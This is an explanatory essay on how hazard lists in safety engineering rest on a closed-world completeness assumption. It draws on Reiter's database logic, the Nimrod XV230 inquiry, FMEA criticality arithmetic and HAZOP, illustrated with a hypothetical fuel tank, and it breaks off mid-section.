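# Hazard Lists in Safety Engineering and the Closed-World Assumption

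## Hazards, safety cases and the closed-world assumption

Safety engineers try to keep systems such as aircraft, chemical plants and oil platforms from killing people or doing other serious harm. They usually begin by listing what could go wrong. They then design a control for each item, gather evidence that the controls work, and argue from that evidence that the system is safe enough to run. The argument depends on the premise, often unwritten, that the list includes everything that matters. Database researchers call this kind of premise a closed-world assumption, and in the 1970s they worked out what it permits and when it misleads.

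### The terms, and a tank

In a hypothetical example, a pump fills a fuel tank. A software controller reads a single level sensor and stops the pump when the fuel reaches the set level. A float switch higher in the tank, separate from the controller, cuts the pump if the fuel reaches it. The accident to prevent is a fire after an overflow.

That fire is a loss, an outcome that the people concerned want to avoid. Losses are usually deaths or injuries, but the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018; definitions reproduced online by the Eclipse Foundation) also includes a damaged vehicle, a failed mission and dissatisfied customers. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss when conditions around the system are unfavourable. For the tank, the hazard is fuel above the brim. Spilled fuel needs a spark to burn, and the tank's designer may be unable to stop someone from parking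 a running engine beside it. The designer therefore controls the fuel level and assumes that any spilled fuel will meet a spark.

NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2025), guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, defines a hazard more broadly, as a "situation with the potential for causing harm", so storing the fuel at all is a hazard. The narrower definition is more useful for asking what a list leaves out, because it ties each hazard to a definite state of the system.

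A hazard list is any finite record of what can go wrong on which someone bases a claim of safety. The term is deliberately loose because the entries vary by method and may be hazards proper, broken parts, departures from an intended flow, or events in a diagram. Four methods are especially common. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts consider how each component could fail and what that would do to the system. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the design piece by piece and asks what would happen if a flow, a pressure or a level departed from what the designer intended. *Ontological Analysis* (Ladkin, 2005) traces this method to the chemical company ICI in 1963. Analysts draw a fault tree by starting from one unwanted event and working down to the combinations of smaller events that would be enough to cause it. In systems-theoretic process analysis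 (STPA), the newest of the four, analysts start from a diagram of who or what controls what and look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances.

The list then goes into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) also requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Australian offshore operators' safety cases must describe an assessment that identifies *all* hazards that could cause a major accident event, meaning one that could kill several people.

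A hazard list needs to include all the hazards that matter because safeguards, risk estimates and emergency plans are attached to its entries. As Turner (2019) points out in *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, a hazard that nobody identifies is therefore left out of every later stage. The premise that a list contains every hazard that matters is called its completeness claim. Ladkin expresses the difficulty with this claim in two questions: have you thought of everything, and if so, how do you know? In his view, neither HAZOP nor FMEA provides a way to answer them.

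### No flight listed, no flight

Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, described the logical version of the problem in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), which became a book chapter the following year. He asked how a question-answering program should treat facts that are absent from its records. In his example, an airline database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, so a person who consults it concludes that the flight does not connect them. Ordinary logic does not support that conclusion, because a list of existing flights does not imply that there are no others.

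Reiter's closed-world assumption supplies the missing step. Write DB for the database and P(c) for a simple positive statement, such as "flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse". The rule is:

if P(c) does not follow from DB, add not-P(c).

A closed-world answer is whatever follows from the database together with all the denials added in this way. A fact is denied only if it does not follow from the database, so a fact that has no entry but can be derived from a general rule in the database is not denied.

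Reiter gave the example of a school with four teachers and three students, whose database records four pairs of who teaches whom. Suppose someone asks which teachers do not teach student B. Under ordinary logic the query returns no names, because the database holds no negative facts. Under the closed-world assumption it returns the two teachers with no recorded link to B, as one would expect. The alternative is to record the negative facts as well, but even this small school has eight of them and only four positive ones. For an airline, the list of flights it does not operate would be absurdly long.

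A program can apply the closed-world assumption by trying to prove a statement and answering "no" when it fails, a rule called negation as failure. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) gave the rule its standard form, under which not-P follows if every possible proof of P fails. The paper also showed that the rule yields only those denials that follow from a "completed" version of the database, in which, roughly, each "if" becomes "if and only if". Suppose an engineer writes that the tank overflows if the controller fails to stop the pump and the float switch jams. As written, the sentence describes one way the tank can overflow, but completing it makes that the only way. An engineer can write the original sentence and then reason from the completed one without any change in the text.

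Nobody worries about gaps in the timetable because the airline decides which flights exist. If a flight is missing from Air Canada's schedule, the airline has not arranged it, so the schedulers cannot have overlooked it. Even then, inferring that an unlisted flight does not exist has limits. In *On Reasoning by Default*, Reiter considered someone who leaves out a direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to Chicago because they do not know whether there is one. The closed-world rule would conclude that there is none. Reiter wrote that the rule presumes perfect knowledge of the domain, a condition he thought most database applications met.

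An engineer chooses a fuel tank's pump, sensor and switch, but does not choose its hazards. How fuel can spill depends on physics, on how the software handles an unusual reading, and on what the night shift does. Analysts therefore have to search for hazards, and the hazard list records what they find. The list would deserve the trust people place in a timetable only if the search covered every state the tank can reach, the analysts judged each state correctly, and the tank in the field stayed the same as the one they analysed.

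This is a demanding requirement, but some systems can meet part of it. A circuit of ten two-position switches has 1,024 states, and a computer can check them all. The check shows that the list is complete for the circuit diagram. The real switches can also corrode or weld shut, and the diagram covers those possibilities only if the people who drew it included them. Gleirscher (2017) notes in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* that hazard identification relies on expert knowledge, and recalling what can go wrong is quite different from checking all 1,024 states. Few engineers would swear that their hazard lists are complete, but their safety arguments can still depend on that premise.

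### Missing entries and missing words

Suppose the tank also has a hose connection near the top, so that a delivery driver can fill it directly. The connection is on the drawings and the analysts know what hoses do, but they never wrote down "overflow during a hose delivery". A longer meeting or a better checklist might well have caught this omission.

Now suppose the analysts described the tank only in terms of the pump, the sensor, the float switch, the hose and the flow of fuel in and out. On a hot afternoon, the fuel in a nearly full tank expands and overflows with the pump off and the hose disconnected. The analysts could list every hazard that combinations of their terms describe and still miss this one, because temperature is not among those terms.

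Logicians keep these failures apart. Reiter, in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory*, separated the closed-world assumption from the domain closure assumption, which is that the individuals occurring in the database are the only ones that exist. In symbols, if c₁ to cₙ are all the names in use, then every x satisfies

x = c₁ or x = c₂ or … or x = cₙ.

The 1977 closed-world rule supports separate conclusions about named items, such as that the hose does not cause an overflow or that the sensor does not. Concluding that nothing else causes an overflow also requires domain closure, the assumption that the named items are the only ones that exist. A hazard list used as proof of safety needs both the rule and domain closure.

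Reiter also named the assumption that different names stand for different things, which can fail for the tank too. The drawings may show separate power supplies for the controller and the float switch when both cables run to one breaker.

Ladkin's remedy for missing words is to write the vocabulary down. The analysts list every object, property and relation in their description of the system. These define a formal language, and the analysts then try to list all the accidents and hazards it can express. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2016) objects to colleagues who call completeness impossible. He argues that a team can show that its list is complete relative to a stated criterion, and should then ask what the criterion does not cover. This seems right, and stating the vocabulary is a real improvement on leaving it unstated.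 But the last step has no criterion of its own, so the team must again rely on careful thought.

The same message describes how the computer scientist Daniel Jackson used formal analysis on an example in a book by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, and found the example's hazard analysis incomplete. Jan Sanders then tried Ladkin's method on the example and found features that Jackson had missed. This is a proponent's anecdote about his own method, so it is weak evidence that the method is better, but it is fairly good evidence that a careful formal analysis can still leave something out. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) makes a similar complaint about whole methods, arguing that HAZOP and fault trees rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are "no longer complete".

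The other option is an open-world reading, which treats anything that is neither on the list nor derivable from it as unknown. An engineer who reads the list this way has to answer "I don't know" when asked whether the tank can overflow in some way that nobody recorded. That answer is honest, but it does not settle whether to switch on the pump.

In *What We Know We Do Not Know*, Ebrahimi, Hänninen and colleagues use the open-world reading to look for hazards in incomplete safety documents. They enumerate the feasible ways of filling the gaps and check each completed version. In a simplified seatbelt warning system, they report a 40.9% gap in the safety classification, with latent hazards in many states that the specification classed as safe. They chose this small example themselves, and the percentage should not be generalized to other systems. The method can expose what the documents leave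 undecided, but only within the finite set of terms used to fill the gaps. If temperature is not among those terms, the method cannot cover the hot afternoon.

### What happens when someone adds an entry

In ordinary logic, adding premises never invalidates a proved conclusion, but under the closed-world assumption it can. While the tank's hazard list has no entry for the hose, the closed-world rule implies that a hose delivery cannot cause an overflow. That conclusion rests only on the missing entry, not on any test that found hose deliveries harmless, so it no longer follows once the list includes the hose.

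When an assumption is withdrawn, other conclusions may have to be withdrawn too. Reiter described a travel consultant who assumes that a client will start from Palo Alto, plans the whole trip, and then learns that the client is in Los Angeles. The consultant can tell which parts of the plan still hold only by having kept track of what depended on the assumption. Reiter suggested storing with each derived fact the defaults that support it. A safety case needs the same kind of record, as the tank example shows. If the pump is the only source of fuel, a float switch that cuts the pump prevents an overflow. Once the hose is on the list, that claim fails too, because cutting the pump doesn't stop fuel coming from a delivery truck.

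Regulators expect such revisions. NOPSEMA wants operators to identify hazards again after a modification, after an accident or dangerous occurrence, when a control proves deficient, and at set intervals. An operator who does this treats the list as closed for the current decision but open to later revision. This is reasonable as long as everyone remembers that ruling out unlisted hazards is provisional.

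The closed-world rule can also produce contradictions when knowledge is partial. For example, a technician might establish after a near-overflow that either the level sensor or the float switch is faulty, but be unable to tell which. The record doesn't prove that the sensor is faulty, so the rule adds that it is not. It does the same for the switch. The database then contains both "one of them is faulty" and "neither is faulty". Reiter found this problem and showed that it cannot arise in a consistent database where every statement has at most one positive part, as plain entries and simple if-then rules do. An either-or entry breaks this condition, and after an incident people often have only either-or knowledge.

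A list can record that some information is missing. Reiter (1983), in *A Sound and Sometimes Complete Query Evaluation Algorithm for Relational Databases*, considered a case where somebody supplies a certain part but nobody knows who. He gave the unknown supplier its own name and did not assume that it differed from the known suppliers. It then no longer follows that supplier A does not supply the part, because A might be the unknown one, but denials about other parts still hold. An engineer could similarly enter "cause not yet identified" after an unexplained overflow. It would then no longer follow that something cannot make the tank overflow just because it is not on the hazard list.

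### Conservative coverage

An engineer does not always need to name every cause. Suppose that instead of listing controller faults, the analysis of the tank assumes that the controller may do anything, including running the pump forever. If the float switch still stops the pump before the fuel reaches the brim, it prevents overflows caused by a stuck sensor, a software bug, a botched update or a saboteur, whether or not anyone thought of them.

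Applied to the whole system, this gives conservative coverage, in which every way the real system can cause harm falls under a case that somebody has shown to be handled, and errors in the analysis only add harmless cases. Let R be the set of ways the real tank can cause the loss, and C the set of cases the analysis handles. Safety requires that R lie inside C. With a list, the analysts build C one entry at a time, and a single missed entry leaves part of R outside. With conservative coverage, they define C by a condition broad enough to include things that could never happen. Handling the extra cases costs some money, perhaps for a switch that guards against something the controller cannot do, but it does not endanger anyone.

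A complete list with a working control for every entry would also put R inside C, so in that sense it is a very demanding form of conservative coverage. But trusting the list requires knowing that the search missed nothing, while trusting the float switch to protect against the controller requires knowing that the switch works, that it cuts the pump in time, and that no controller fault can disable it.

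Those are also assumptions, and the condition can turn out to be too narrow. "The controller may do anything" covers controller faults that nobody has named, but not an overflow caused by the hose or the hot afternoon. The engineer could widen the condition to "fuel may overflow for any reason". The float switch cannot handle that, but a large enough containment wall might. Somebody would then have to check that the wall holds and that there is never more fuel than the wall can contain.

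## How a list of hazards becomes a claim of safety

Few engineers can put a containment wall around everything that might go wrong, so most safety cases depend on a hazard list. The argument usually has three steps:

1. Every hazard on the list is under acceptable control.
2. The list contains every hazard that matters.
3. So the system is acceptably safe.

Step 2 is the claim that the list of hazards is complete. Without it, an engineer can conclude that the listed hazards are under control, but not that the system is safe.

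A smaller gap is that fifty hazards can each carry an acceptable risk but together carry a large one, and two minor faults can be dangerous when they coincide. NOPSEMA warns operators against dismissing such coincidences as "double jeopardy" events, because major accidents usually have several causes. An analyst can add up the small risks and give each dangerous combination its own entry, but those entries make the list much longer and harder to complete.

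### Evidence for completeness

Engineers can support step 1 with evidence about the system. For example, they can raise the fuel tank's float switch a thousand times and count how often it fails to cut the pump. The evidence for step 2 is mostly about the people who wrote the list. NOPSEMA asks operators to check the quality of their hazard identification, partly to make sure they have found every hazard that could cause a major accident. Its checks cover the team's qualifications and experience, the involvement of the workforce, the suitability of the method, the accuracy of the project documents and the time available. The tank's analysts could pass all these checks and still leave the hot afternoon off their list.

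This evidence has some value, because careless teams presumably miss more. How much value it has depends on how often careful teams miss things too. Let C be "the list is complete" and E be "a competent team used a recognised method and had enough time". In odds form, Bayes's rule is:

odds of C given E = prior odds of C × P(E | C) / P(E | not C).

If competent teams often produce incomplete lists, the last ratio is close to 1 and E barely changes the odds. An engineer therefore needs measurements of how often such teams and methods miss a hazard.

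Incident records are an exception, since they are evidence about the plant itself or similar plants. NOPSEMA recommends using them to check that no known hazards have been missed, but warns that past incidents are unlikely to represent the full range of possible incidents.

Newer frameworks ask for an explicit argument about completeness. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, write that a safety case for a self-driving vehicle must argue for confidence that its developers have identified all relevant accidents, hazards and causes. Their template has separate branches for the organisation's processes, the design of the vehicle, and the hazards that come to light in operation. Before launch the operational branch has little to offer, and the branch on processes is there to give readers a reason to trust the rest. The template is a clear improvement on silence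 about step 2, although much of the initial support still comes from the quality of the organisation. (Both authors work for a company that advises vehicle developers on safety.)

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people on board died. Fuel had touched a very hot air duct in a compartment the crew could not reach. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before.

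The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave published the findings of his independent inquiry as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case and a Ministry of Defence project team the third. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

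The hazard log listed the duct as hazard H73. But BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. Because the two groups overlap, the percentages cannot be added to get the share left unfinished. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* gives the unclassified share as "over 30%", so the summary's 30% may be rounded.

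The analysts missed the most likely route by which fuel reached the duct. A tank near the compartment had a blow-off valve, which could release fuel during air-to-air refuelling. The fuel could then run back along the outside of the fuselage and re-enter through joints and seals. Earlier flights had shown that this could happen. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so Haddon-Cave had to judge which route was most likely, and the RAF's Board of Inquiry had thought a leaking fuel coupling equally likely. If Haddon-Cave was right, the valve and the duct both worked as designed, and fuel could reach the duct without any part of the aircraft breaking.

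The safety case listed fire detection and suppression in the compartment, which had neither. It also stated that the duct was in use only while the engines started, but crews routinely used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a coupling leak at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet had about thirty such leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006.

In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session. According to the executive summary, BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified at several handover meetings in 2004. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team, which had not read them carefully, later rated H73 "Tolerable". In the same speech, Haddon-Cave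 called the safety case "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's own third phase.

Much of this was a failure of step 1, because the duct was on the list and nobody dealt with it properly. A more complete list might have changed nothing. The blow-off valve was a failure of step 2, of the simpler kind in which the analysts could have described the hazard in terms they already had but never listed it. The Review concluded that a competent safety case would have caught both dangers.

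The process checks would have helped here. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods at their base could have corrected the claim about the duct, but few of them knew that the safety case existed. The organisations involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years, so they had little reason to look for anything missing from the hazard log.

### Four objections

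Safety engineers can reasonably object to the charge that they make a closed-world assumption. One test of their objections is whether anyone has set aside money for unlisted hazards, tested a protection against them, or given them a probability. If nobody has, the people who decide to operate are treating those hazards as absent, even if everyone involved would admit that some exist. By this test, two of the four objections below partly succeed.

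**Regulators admit that lists are incomplete.** NOPSEMA tells operators that if earlier studies found no hazards, this may only mean that the studies were inadequate. It also asks them to leave spare time in the schedule for further hazard identification, and to collect afterthoughts from participants in the weeks after a workshop. People will find some missing hazards in this extra time. When it runs out, the engineer makes no allowance for the hazards still missing and draws the same conclusion in step 3 as if there were none.

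Safety law often holds a company responsible only for harm that it could reasonably have foreseen. An engineer could therefore read "every hazard that matters" in step 2 as "every foreseeable hazard", which is a more modest claim. Even this claim needs evidence, because people can miss a foreseeable hazard. Anyone who had studied the Nimrod's service records, for example, could have foreseen fuel running back from the blow-off valve. Restricting the claim to foreseeable hazards is sensible for deciding whom to blame, but it leaves the other hazards with no money, test or probability assigned to them, and those can also set an aircraft on fire. Step 3 should therefore conclude only that the system is acceptably safe against foreseeable hazards.

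Engineers revise their hazard lists. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* asks them to keep the log throughout the system's life, review it regularly, and close obsolete entries instead of deleting them. A review by itself only gives engineers another chance to search for hazards that aren't on the list.

Wagner and Carlan go further by attaching measurements to the claims in a safety case. Some of these count crashes and near misses during operation. A crash counts whether or not anyone had listed its cause, so the measurements can show that a safety claim is wrong because of an unlisted hazard. Wagner and Carlan say that a bad result may justify grounding the fleet, but they acknowledge that at launch there is too little data for much confidence. The approach also works best when small warnings come before large accidents and somebody acts on them. The Nimrod fleet, for example,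 had decades of fuel leaks, but its safety case still described leaks as improbable.

Some lists have a catch-all entry. Suppose the tank's list ends with "overflow from any other cause". The list now covers every cause of overflow, so for overflows step 2 is true by definition. But step 1 now requires somebody to show that "any other cause" is under control. A large enough containment wall would be sufficient, but "competent staff and regular maintenance" would not.

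The owner could also reserve part of the tolerated overflow rate for unlisted causes. If the owner tolerates ten overflows in 100,000 years, and the listed causes add up to eight, then two are left for everything else. The owner still needs evidence that unlisted causes stay within that allowance, perhaps from the overflow records of many similar tanks.

NOPSEMA discourages vague entries, and even "corrosion" may be too general, because people need to know where it can occur and how fast. A catch-all entry adds nothing useful unless it comes with a control that works for unnamed causes or evidence of how often they occur.

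### Stating completeness as a claim

Safety engineers often present their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses diagrams to link a main claim to its evidence through smaller claims and the reasoning that connects them. Tim Kelly of the University of York developed reusable patterns for these diagrams in *Arguing Safety* (1998). In the usual hazard-based pattern, the engineer supports the claim that the system is safe with one smaller claim for each *identified* hazard, using the hazard log as context. The engineer then needs a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the log is complete.

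The separation matters because the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" covers only the hazards a team has found. It is true of an empty hazard log, and it is easier to make true with a short log than with a long one, so a team that searches badly has less to prove. Haddon-Cave and the Military Aviation Authority both report that Kelly gave this statement as an example of a safety-case trap in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008). He objected that engineers cite the hazard log as if it settled the claim, when the real argument about mitigation is messier. The wording also makes it easy to forget to ask whether the log is complete.

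Another option is to weaken the conclusion. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid advised engineers to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" for a similar reason. According to the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the British government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, but rejected the new name. A weaker conclusion is easier to support from step 1, but someone still has to decide whether the aircraft should fly.

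*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) divides the case into two arguments. The safety argument connects the hazards to their controls, and a separate confidence argument gives reasons to trust each inference and piece of evidence in the safety argument. The paper uses the term "assurance deficit" for a gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. For the tank, one deficit might be that the analysts never spoke to a delivery driver. The engineers can then speak to one or explain why they can tolerate the gap.

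Writing down a gap as a deficit is better than a general assurance that the team was competent, because it gives people something definite to fix. It works less well for gaps that nobody can describe. "We may have missed something" is true of every hazard list, and writing it down as a deficit doesn't show how large the deficit is.

### When the search for doubts stops

In *Eliminative Argumentation*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015) argue that people should become more confident in a claim as they eliminate reasons to doubt it, an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon. They call these reasons defeaters. A defeater may cast doubt on the claim itself, as "a hose delivery can overflow the tank" does, or on the evidence, for example because the tester tried the float switch only in clean fuel. It may also cast doubt on the inference. The doubt about step 2 is of this kind, because the controls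 may cover every listed cause and the tank may still overflow from another.

Confidence is written as i|n, where n is the number of defeaters identified and i is the number eliminated. The notation is a count, not a probability. Suppose the tank's reviewers raise twelve defeaters and eliminate all of them, for a score of 12|12. Someone then thinks of the hot afternoon, and the score becomes 12|13, even though the tank has not changed and the reviewers now know more about it. They would have kept a perfect score if they had stopped looking a day earlier, because n leaves out defeaters that nobody has raised.

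Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) set a stricter standard in *Assurance 2.0*. They want the justification for a claim to be indefeasible, which means roughly that no further information would overturn it, and they want the reasoning to be deductive wherever possible. An argument that proceeds hazard by hazard is deductively valid only if it includes the claim that the list of hazards is complete, so that claim has to be stated. Developers and assessors must look for defeaters, meaning information that would overturn the justification, and record how they answered them. Someone must also judge whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

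Nobody can establish literal indefeasibility for a real machine, because it concerns information that nobody has yet. In practice, the assessors decide that they have looked hard enough and that no credible defeater remains. They may have run out of ideas, time or money. These are facts about the assessors, and similar facts about the team supported the original list. A decision to operate on that basis treats the defeaters that nobody raised as absent, which applies the closed-world assumption again, this time to a list of doubts. Assessors can always add "There may be other defeaters" to that list, and no amount of searching eliminates it.

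The second list is still worth making. A different group can write it and try to prove the first group wrong, so that a hazard is left out only if both groups miss it. How much this helps depends on how differently the two groups think. If both work from the same drawings and use the same vocabulary, they may well both miss the hot afternoon.

Sometimes the search can stop for a reason that concerns the system itself. Let m be the mass of liquid in the tank, ρ its average density, and V the volume that the tank can hold below the brim. If the liquid is still, it overflows only when

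m/ρ > V.

Any cause of such an overflow must add liquid, lower its density or reduce the volume available. The hose adds liquid, the hot afternoon lowers the density, and a dent or a tilt reduces the volume. A reviewer can keep thinking of causes, but each must change at least one of these three quantities, and the engineer can ask what limits each quantity. The argument assumes that the liquid is still, but an earthquake could slosh fuel over the brim of a tank that is only three-quarters full.

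## Failure modes and deviations: what FMEA and HAZOP leave out

Engineers rarely have a simple law for analysing a whole refinery or aircraft, so they fill in tables instead. An FMEA table has a row for each way a part can fail, and a HAZOP table has a row for each departure from the design intention. The tables prompt analysts to look in places they would otherwise skip, but analysts can easily leave out an accident that does not fit the table's format.

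### Filling in an FMEA

Analysts who follow the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), better known as MIL-STD-1629A, work through eight steps:

1. Define the system: what it does, in what surroundings, and what would count as a failure.
2. Draw block diagrams that show how its parts depend on one another.
3. Identify the ways each part and connection could fail, and trace the effect of each failure on the part, the system and the mission.
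4. Assume the worst consequence and give the failure mode a severity category, from I (it may kill someone or destroy the weapon system) to IV (it only causes unscheduled repairs).
5. Note how an operator would detect the failure and what would compensate for it.
6. Propose changes that would eliminate the failure or control its risk.
7. Work out what else those changes would affect.
8. Write up the analysis, including the problems that design changes could not correct.

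For the tank's level sensor, one row might begin with the failure mode "sticks at one reading". The local effect is a false reading. At the next level up, the controller may keep the pump running. The end effect is an overflow and possibly a fatal fire, so the failure mode belongs in category I. Nobody would notice the failure until someone measured the fuel by hand, but the float switch compensates for it.

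This row applies regardless of why the sensor sticks. Dirt, a bent arm and a cause nobody has ever seen all have the same effect, so the row may cover more causes than the analysts had in mind.

To find failure modes, analysts compare each output with seven typical conditions. A part may operate too early, fail to start on time, work intermittently, fail to stop on time, lose its output or deliver a degraded output. The seventh condition covers any other failure peculiar to the system. These prompts suit the tank well because the pump's most important failure is not stopping on time.

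The search covers only the parts the analysts decide to examine. They may treat the sensor as a single item, or give separate rows to its float, wiring and circuit board. The Department of Defense generally advises against going into more detail than analysts need to identify the critical items. This saves a lot of work, but analysts cannot be sure which items are critical until they have looked, so they decide how deep to search partly by guessing what they would find.

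The 1980 procedures do not apply to software, so a programming error that keeps the pump running does not get its own row. Analysts can also list functions instead of hardware, and a row for "the command to stop the pump never arrives" would then cover a programming error and any other cause of the missing command.

The analysts must also list any items they left out and give a reason for each. More hazard lists should include such a record, although it can only cover deliberate omissions.

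### Mode shares that always add up to one

Analysts can follow an FMEA with a criticality analysis, which ranks the failure modes by severity and likelihood. The criticality number of a failure mode is

Cₘ = β × α × λ × t.

Here β is the effect probability, the chance that the failure has the stated effect once it happens. The mode share α is the fraction of the part's failures that take this form, λ is the part's failure rate, and t is its operating time. Adding the numbers for all of a part's modes in one severity category gives the expected number of system failures of that severity from the part.

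Suppose the tank's sensor fails twice in every million hours and runs all year, which is 8,760 hours, so λ × t is 0.01752. To keep the arithmetic to the sensor, suppose also that nobody has fitted the float switch yet. The analysts list three modes:

| Failure mode | Mode share α | Overflow probability β | Overflows a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks at one reading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00438 |
| Reads low | 0.3 | 1 | 0.00526 |
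| Reads high | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.00964 |

A sensor that reads low lets the pump keep running, while one that reads high stops it early. A stuck sensor does one or the other, depending on where it sticks. The total is about 0.0096 overflows a year, or roughly one a century.

According to the Department of Defense, a part's mode shares add up to one if the analysts have listed all its potential failure modes. This is correct if each failure also counts under only one mode. The software company PTC states that condition in its help pages and adds that overlapping modes can take the total above one. For example, a sensor that sticks at a low reading is both stuck and reading low, so the analysts must decide which row the failure belongs in.

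The shares can add up to 1 even when the list is incomplete, because analysts can divide all of a part's failures among the modes they wrote down. An analyst who listed only "sticks at one reading" would give that mode a share of 1, and the total would still be 1 with two of the three modes missing.

Software can enforce this total. The instructions in ReliaSoft's *MIL-1629A Criticality Analysis* require the shares for each item to add up to exactly 1. ReliaWiki's *Criticality Analysis* gives an alternative formula that divides each mode's probability by the total for the listed modes, so the shares add up to 1 automatically. These rules catch arithmetic errors, but they also leave no share for a mode missing from the list, which sets the probability that the sensor fails in an unlisted way to zero. An analyst who completes the column therefore accepts the closed-world assumption.

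Now suppose the sensor has a fourth failure mode. Residue builds up on it and makes it respond slowly, so its reading is right in a tank at rest but too low while the tank is filling. One failure in ten is of this kind, and it always causes an overflow. If the other modes keep their proportions, the corrected table is:

| Failure mode | Mode share α | Overflow probability β | Overflows a year |
|---|---|---|---|
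| Sticks at one reading | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.00394 |
| Reads low | 0.27 | 1 | 0.00473 |
| Reads high | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds slowly | 0.1 | 1 | 0.00175 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.01042 |

The first table had no row for slow response, but its shares still added up to one. Adding that row lowers the number for the stuck sensor from 0.00438 to 0.00394, although nobody has learned anything new about sticking. The old number included failures that should have been counted as slow response.

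This redistribution also limits the error. Let u be the omitted mode's true share, βᵤ its effect probability, and β̄ the average effect probability of the listed modes, weighted by their shares. Then

true total − calculated total = λ × t × u × (βᵤ − β̄).

For the sensor, β̄ is 0.55, so the difference is 0.01752 × 0.1 × 0.45, or about 0.0008 overflows a year. The calculated total is too low if the omitted mode is more dangerous than the listed modes on average, and too high if it is less dangerous.

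An engineer who worries about missing modes can set every β to 1. The total is then λ × t, about 0.0175 overflows a year, and no further mode can raise it, because the calculation already treats every sensor failure as an overflow. This is a small example of conservative coverage. It raises the estimate by less than a factor of two here, which seems acceptable if the engineer no longer has to trust the list of modes.

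The limit holds only if λ counts every failure. Analysts take failure rates from tests of the same equipment if they can, and otherwise from handbooks or experience with similar parts. A technician who checks a slow sensor in a tank at rest will find that it reads correctly and may record no fault. The slow response is then missing from both the list of modes and the failure rate, so setting every β to 1 doesn't account for it. The formula also assumes that λ is constant, as ReliaWiki points out. That assumption is doubtful for a sensor that residue slowly clogs.

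The Department of Defense warns that criticality numbers rest on subjective judgements and should only indicate relative priorities. Analysts who follow this advice avoid treating 0.0096 as a measured overflow rate. The advice helps less with a missing mode, which is not ranked and so gets no attention however dangerous it is. A better precaution would be to add a row called "fails in a way not listed", with a share above zero and an effect probability of 1. The analyst would have to justify the share, but leaving the row out amounts to setting it to zero, usually without justification.

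### Working through a HAZOP

HAZOP starts from the process inside the equipment. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend a team of about five to eight people, including designers, operators and an experienced chair who is independent of the operator. The team divides the plant into nodes, sections small enough to discuss on their own, such as a pipe or a vessel. The designer explains what each node is for and how it should behave.

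The team then picks a parameter, such as flow or temperature, and combines it with guide words. Each combination that makes sense is a deviation. For each deviation, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and decides whether anyone needs to act. After the last guide word, the chair marks the pipe on the drawing as finished and moves to the next one. At the end, the team reviews the whole drawing with another set of guide words.

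Suppose the tank's fill line should carry diesel from a supply tank at 200 litres a minute until the controller stops the pump. The meanings below follow Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, a review of the method, and the other entries are for the hypothetical tank:

| Guide word | Meaning | Deviation in the fill line | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
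| No | None of the intention happens | No flow | Someone left a valve shut |
| More | A quantity is too high | 300 litres a minute | A larger replacement pump |
| Less | A quantity is too low | 100 litres a minute | A clogged filter |
| As well as | The intention happens, with something extra | Water arrives with the diesel | Rain in the supply tank |
| Part of | Only some of the intention happens | Filling stops halfway | The pump trips |
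| Reverse | The opposite happens | Diesel runs back to the supply tank | A faulty non-return valve |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | Petrol arrives | A delivery to the wrong supply tank |

The larger pump shows what HAZOP adds. It works perfectly, so there would be no reason to give it a row in an FMEA of the parts. But it delivers more fuel between the controller's stop command and the moment it stops turning. The petrol also matters because it is lighter than diesel, so a float sits lower in it and the float switch cuts the pump at a higher fuel level.

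HAZOP may also help analysts identify the possibility of overflow on a hot afternoon. Mocellin and colleagues list temperature among twenty parameters for teams to consider, and they give external conditions as a typical cause of "more temperature". A team that takes the tank as a node and goes through those parameters therefore has temperature as a prompt, which the earlier analysts lacked.

### When the guide words cover every deviation

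The New South Wales guidelines state that the questions will explore "every conceivable way in which operation could deviate from the design intention". There is a good argument for this. Let x be the flow in the fill line, and let the intended range run from a to b. Every possible flow satisfies exactly one of

x < a, a ≤ x ≤ b, x > b.

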